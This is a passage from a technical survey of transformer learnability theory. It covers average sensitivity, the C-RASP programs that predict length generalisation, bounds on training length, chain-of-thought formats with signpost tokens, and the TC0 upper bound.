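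$$\mathrm{as}_n(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\big|\{\, i : f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i}) \,\}\big|$$

Here $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. For parity, every flip changes the answer, so the average sensitivity is $n$. For majority, a flip can change the answer only when the vote is as close as possible. With 101 bits, about 16% of random strings have a 51 to 50 split, and flipping any of the 51 majority bits in such a string changes the answer. The average sensitivity of majority is therefore about 8, compared with 101 for parity. In general, majority's average sensitivity grows only as $\sqrt n$.

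A single token shifts a softmax average by only about $1/n$, as in Hahn's earlier argument. A network that computes parity on long strings must therefore amplify tiny differences, which also makes it sensitive to small changes in its weights. Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer can fit a highly sensitive function only at a very steep minimum of the training loss, where a small change in the weights raises the loss sharply. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that these solutions also fill only a small volume of weight space, so training is less likely to reach one.

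Hahn and Rofin tested this by training transformers on increasingly long strings and measuring how steep the loss was around the solutions. The loss became steeper with length for parity but did not change significantly for majority. Their theory therefore distinguishes between two tasks that are both in TC0, which the circuit bound cannot do.

The argument assumes yes/no functions and uniformly random bits. It describes the solutions but not the path training takes, so a steep minimum makes failure plausible without proving it. It is also less convincing for eight bits than for long strings, because the minimum gets steeper as the strings get longer. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that sensitivity is closest to the real cause but do not test this directly.

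Low sensitivity does not guarantee success. When the models had to find the parity of two or three bits at fixed hidden positions, at least one run succeeded at every size, but no more than one of 25 did at size 64 and above. When the input named the positions instead, the models could not learn the task. The answer still depends on very few bits, but the model must look them up before combining them.

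High sensitivity does not rule out success either, since London and Kanade's transformers learned parity once training included intermediate targets.

### C-RASP and length generalisation

A C-RASP program can count how many positions up to the current one satisfy a condition, and it can compare such counts. The following program checks brackets of one type:

```
open(i)  = number of "(" up to position i
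close(i) = number of ")" up to position i
bad(i)   = close(i) > open(i)
accept if open(n) = close(n) and no position is bad
```

The string `())(` has as many opening as closing brackets, but the program rejects it because, by the third position, two brackets have closed and only one has opened. A transformer can run such a program with attention heads that average over all earlier positions.

C-RASP has no program for parity, because it can compare counts but cannot test whether an arbitrarily large count is odd. It also has no program for checking two types of bracket with unlimited nesting. In `([)]`, closing brackets of each type never outnumber the opening ones and the totals match, but the brackets cross. Both tasks are in TC0, so C-RASP describes a strictly smaller class than TC0.

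In 2025, Xinting Huang and colleagues proved that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks with C-RASP programs, if an idealised procedure does the learning. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) describe this procedure and build on it in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. For each length $n$, the procedure is limited to finite-precision transformers in which the effect of position depends only on the distance between tokens and vanishes beyond some distance. It favours the simplest of those correct on all inputs up to length $n$. If the task has a C-RASP program, the chosen transformer is also correct on longer inputs once $n$ is large enough.

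The theorem covers transformers without position encodings. A second version for absolute encodings uses an extension of C-RASP that can also test a position's remainder modulo a fixed number and refer to nearby positions. Real training differs from this procedure because it uses only a sample of the inputs and may not find the simplest solution.

Experiments have nevertheless largely supported the theory's predictions. Altabaa and colleagues found that transformers generalised to 256 bits on majority, which has a C-RASP program, but not on parity. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives a polynomial-time method for deciding whether a regular language has a C-RASP program. In its experiments, transformers generalised reliably on languages with such a program, while accuracy on the others collapsed soon after the training length. *Length Generalization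 for Transformers via Compression* (2026) likewise describes C-RASP as a very close match to the tasks on which transformers generalise in length.

Altabaa and colleagues found that whether transformers generalised to longer inputs did not always match whether C-RASP has a program for the task. They proved that C-RASP has no program for one-hop induction, yet some of their transformers generalised on it to eight times the training length. C-RASP has programs for brackets with limited nesting, but none of the tested combinations generalised to 256 pairs.

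They trace the first error to C-RASP's model of attention, which gives every earlier position the same weight, whereas real attention can select a position by its content. For a family of lookup tasks with keys of $m$ bits, they prove that C-RASP programs need size at least proportional to $2^m/m$, while a single softmax head needs width proportional to $m$. The theorem of Xinting Huang and colleagues remains valid because it does not claim to cover every position encoding, but C-RASP does not cover everything that trained transformers learn.

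### How long the training strings must be

The theorem on C-RASP guarantees success once the training strings are long enough, but it doesn't specify a sufficient length. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can compute one for C-RASP programs or for transformers in general. Such an algorithm would make it possible to decide whether two C-RASP programs always agree, by running both on every string up to that length, and this problem is undecidable. The same paper gives an exponential bound on the length for a weaker fragment of C-RASP that matches fixed-precision transformers.

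*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) studies the tradeoff between the length and number of training strings. Its transformers have fixed precision, no position encodings and a mask that also hides the current position. The proof compares the trained network with the correct one using an automaton that can never return to a state it has left. If the longest path through this automaton has at most $C$ steps, two networks that agree on every string up to length $C$ agree on all strings.

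Suppose training uses $N$ random strings of length up to $K$ over an alphabet of $s$ symbols. With high probability, the error on strings of any greater length is then at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N \cdot \Pr\big[\mathrm{Bin}(K, 1/s) \ge C\big]}$$

The probability in the denominator is the chance of at least $C$ successes in $K$ independent trials, each with success probability $1/s$. It is a lower bound on how often a random string takes the automaton to a final state. For $s = 2$ and $C = 20$, it is about one in a million at $K = 20$ and about 0.56 at $K = 40$. Doubling the length of the strings therefore reduces the number of strings needed for the same guarantee by a factor of about 590,000. Well beyond that length, longer strings help little, and adding examples helps more.

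This is a reason to include some long strings in the training data, and Henry and colleagues report that their experiments support the prediction. The theorem is less useful for calculating a safe training length for a real model, because the proven value of $C$ can be enormous. It also covers only constant-precision networks, which stay within AC0 and so cannot recognise majority or parity at all lengths. The learning procedure is also idealised, and one version draws random weights until it finds a network that fits the data.

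### What chain of thought can learn

Transformers that generate polynomially many tokens can solve every problem in P if someone chooses the weights. Kraus and colleagues ask which of these solutions a transformer can learn from short examples and still apply correctly to longer ones. They prove that if a C-RASP program with a fixed finite alphabet can decide a language by generating a chain of thought, the language is in TC0. This holds for chains of any length and for the version of C-RASP with position tests.

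Kraus and colleagues conclude that, for a language outside TC0, the idealised learner of Xinting Huang and colleagues must fail to generalise at infinitely many training lengths if the test inputs are longer by some suitable amount. They do not specify this amount, so the result does not imply failure at, say, twice the training length. It also does not prove that gradient descent must fail. The learner is defined only for models with absolute position encodings or none, though Kraus and colleagues expect a similar failure for rotary encodings and ALiBi, which lowers attention scores with distance.

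The difficulty is finding the right information in the text. A model that composes permutations of five objects by writing down each new order must find the next permutation in the prompt at every step. A C-RASP program can count how many orders it has already written, but it cannot use that count to select the next permutation. Finding the latest of several values recorded for the same item is similarly difficult for C-RASP.

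Kraus and colleagues remove both obstacles by changing the format. They give each item a unique *signpost* token, so the model can match a token in its own output with the same token in the prompt. They also record changes instead of values. If a bit starts at 0, its current value is 1 exactly when the text contains one more change from 0 to 1 than from 1 to 0, so the model doesn't have to find the last change. With this format, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine, using a chain whose length is proportional to the machine's running time plus the input length.

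This does not contradict the negative result, because the number of signposts must grow with the input. A real model with a context of $N$ tokens would need a finite number, about $N/2$. Kraus and colleagues point out that Yu Huang and colleagues' permutation experiments, described in the previous section, also depend on a growing set of identifiers.

A good format can help even without signposts. For parity, the model writes E and O alternately until it has written one more letter than the input has 1s. The string 1101 contains three 1s, so the model writes

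```
E O E O
```

The last letter gives the answer, odd. At each step, the model only compares the number of letters written with the number of 1s, which C-RASP can do.

Kraus and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on sequences of up to 30 tokens and tested them on up to 60. For parity, this kind of format worked at twice the training length, while an ordinary chain of thought failed. For permutations of five objects, models with signposts performed well up to 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes improved performance further. These figures come from the three best runs, so they are better evidence of what training can achieve than of its typical results.

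In *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, Wei (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from this work, arguing that transformers cannot learn to interpret sentences of unlimited nesting depth. The reason given is that evaluating phrases such as "both … and …" and "either … or …" is as hard as evaluating Boolean formulas. On SLOG, a benchmark of unfamiliar sentence structures, transformers scored 40.6%, while a system with built-in rules for combining meanings scored 70.8%.

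The theorem supports this conclusion only for the idealised learner and a finite alphabet, and only if TC0 ≠ NC1. The benchmark scores don't test it. SLOG's nesting depth goes up to 12, and a constant-depth circuit can evaluate any Boolean formula of depth 12 or less. If the transformers fail on these sentences, they fail on a problem inside TC0. Wei also acknowledges that a TC0 function could get a perfect score on any finite benchmark.

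### What the worst-case bound adds

The TC0 upper bound predicts none of these failures, but it can still be useful because it requires no theory of training. As long as the assumptions on depth and precision hold, it applies to every choice of weights, whatever data set or optimiser produced them.

Changes to training or architecture can reduce or remove limits on learning. Intermediate targets made parity learnable, as did extra labels and a new input order for the edge question. Changing the position embeddings has improved addition. But if TC0 ≠ NC1, no such change can make a fixed-depth, log-precision transformer compose permutations of five objects at every length in a single pass. That would require changing an assumption of the theorem, for example by letting the depth grow with input length or letting the model generate intermediate tokens.

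The bound is also an outer limit for theories of learning. C-RASP lies strictly inside TC0, and Kraus and colleagues use TC0 to state what their learner cannot achieve even with a chain of thought. Within that limit, predictions depend on the learner, the position encoding and the training data. TC0 excludes only two of Altabaa and colleagues' 19 tasks, so any forecast for the other 17 has to come from a narrower theory or from experiments.
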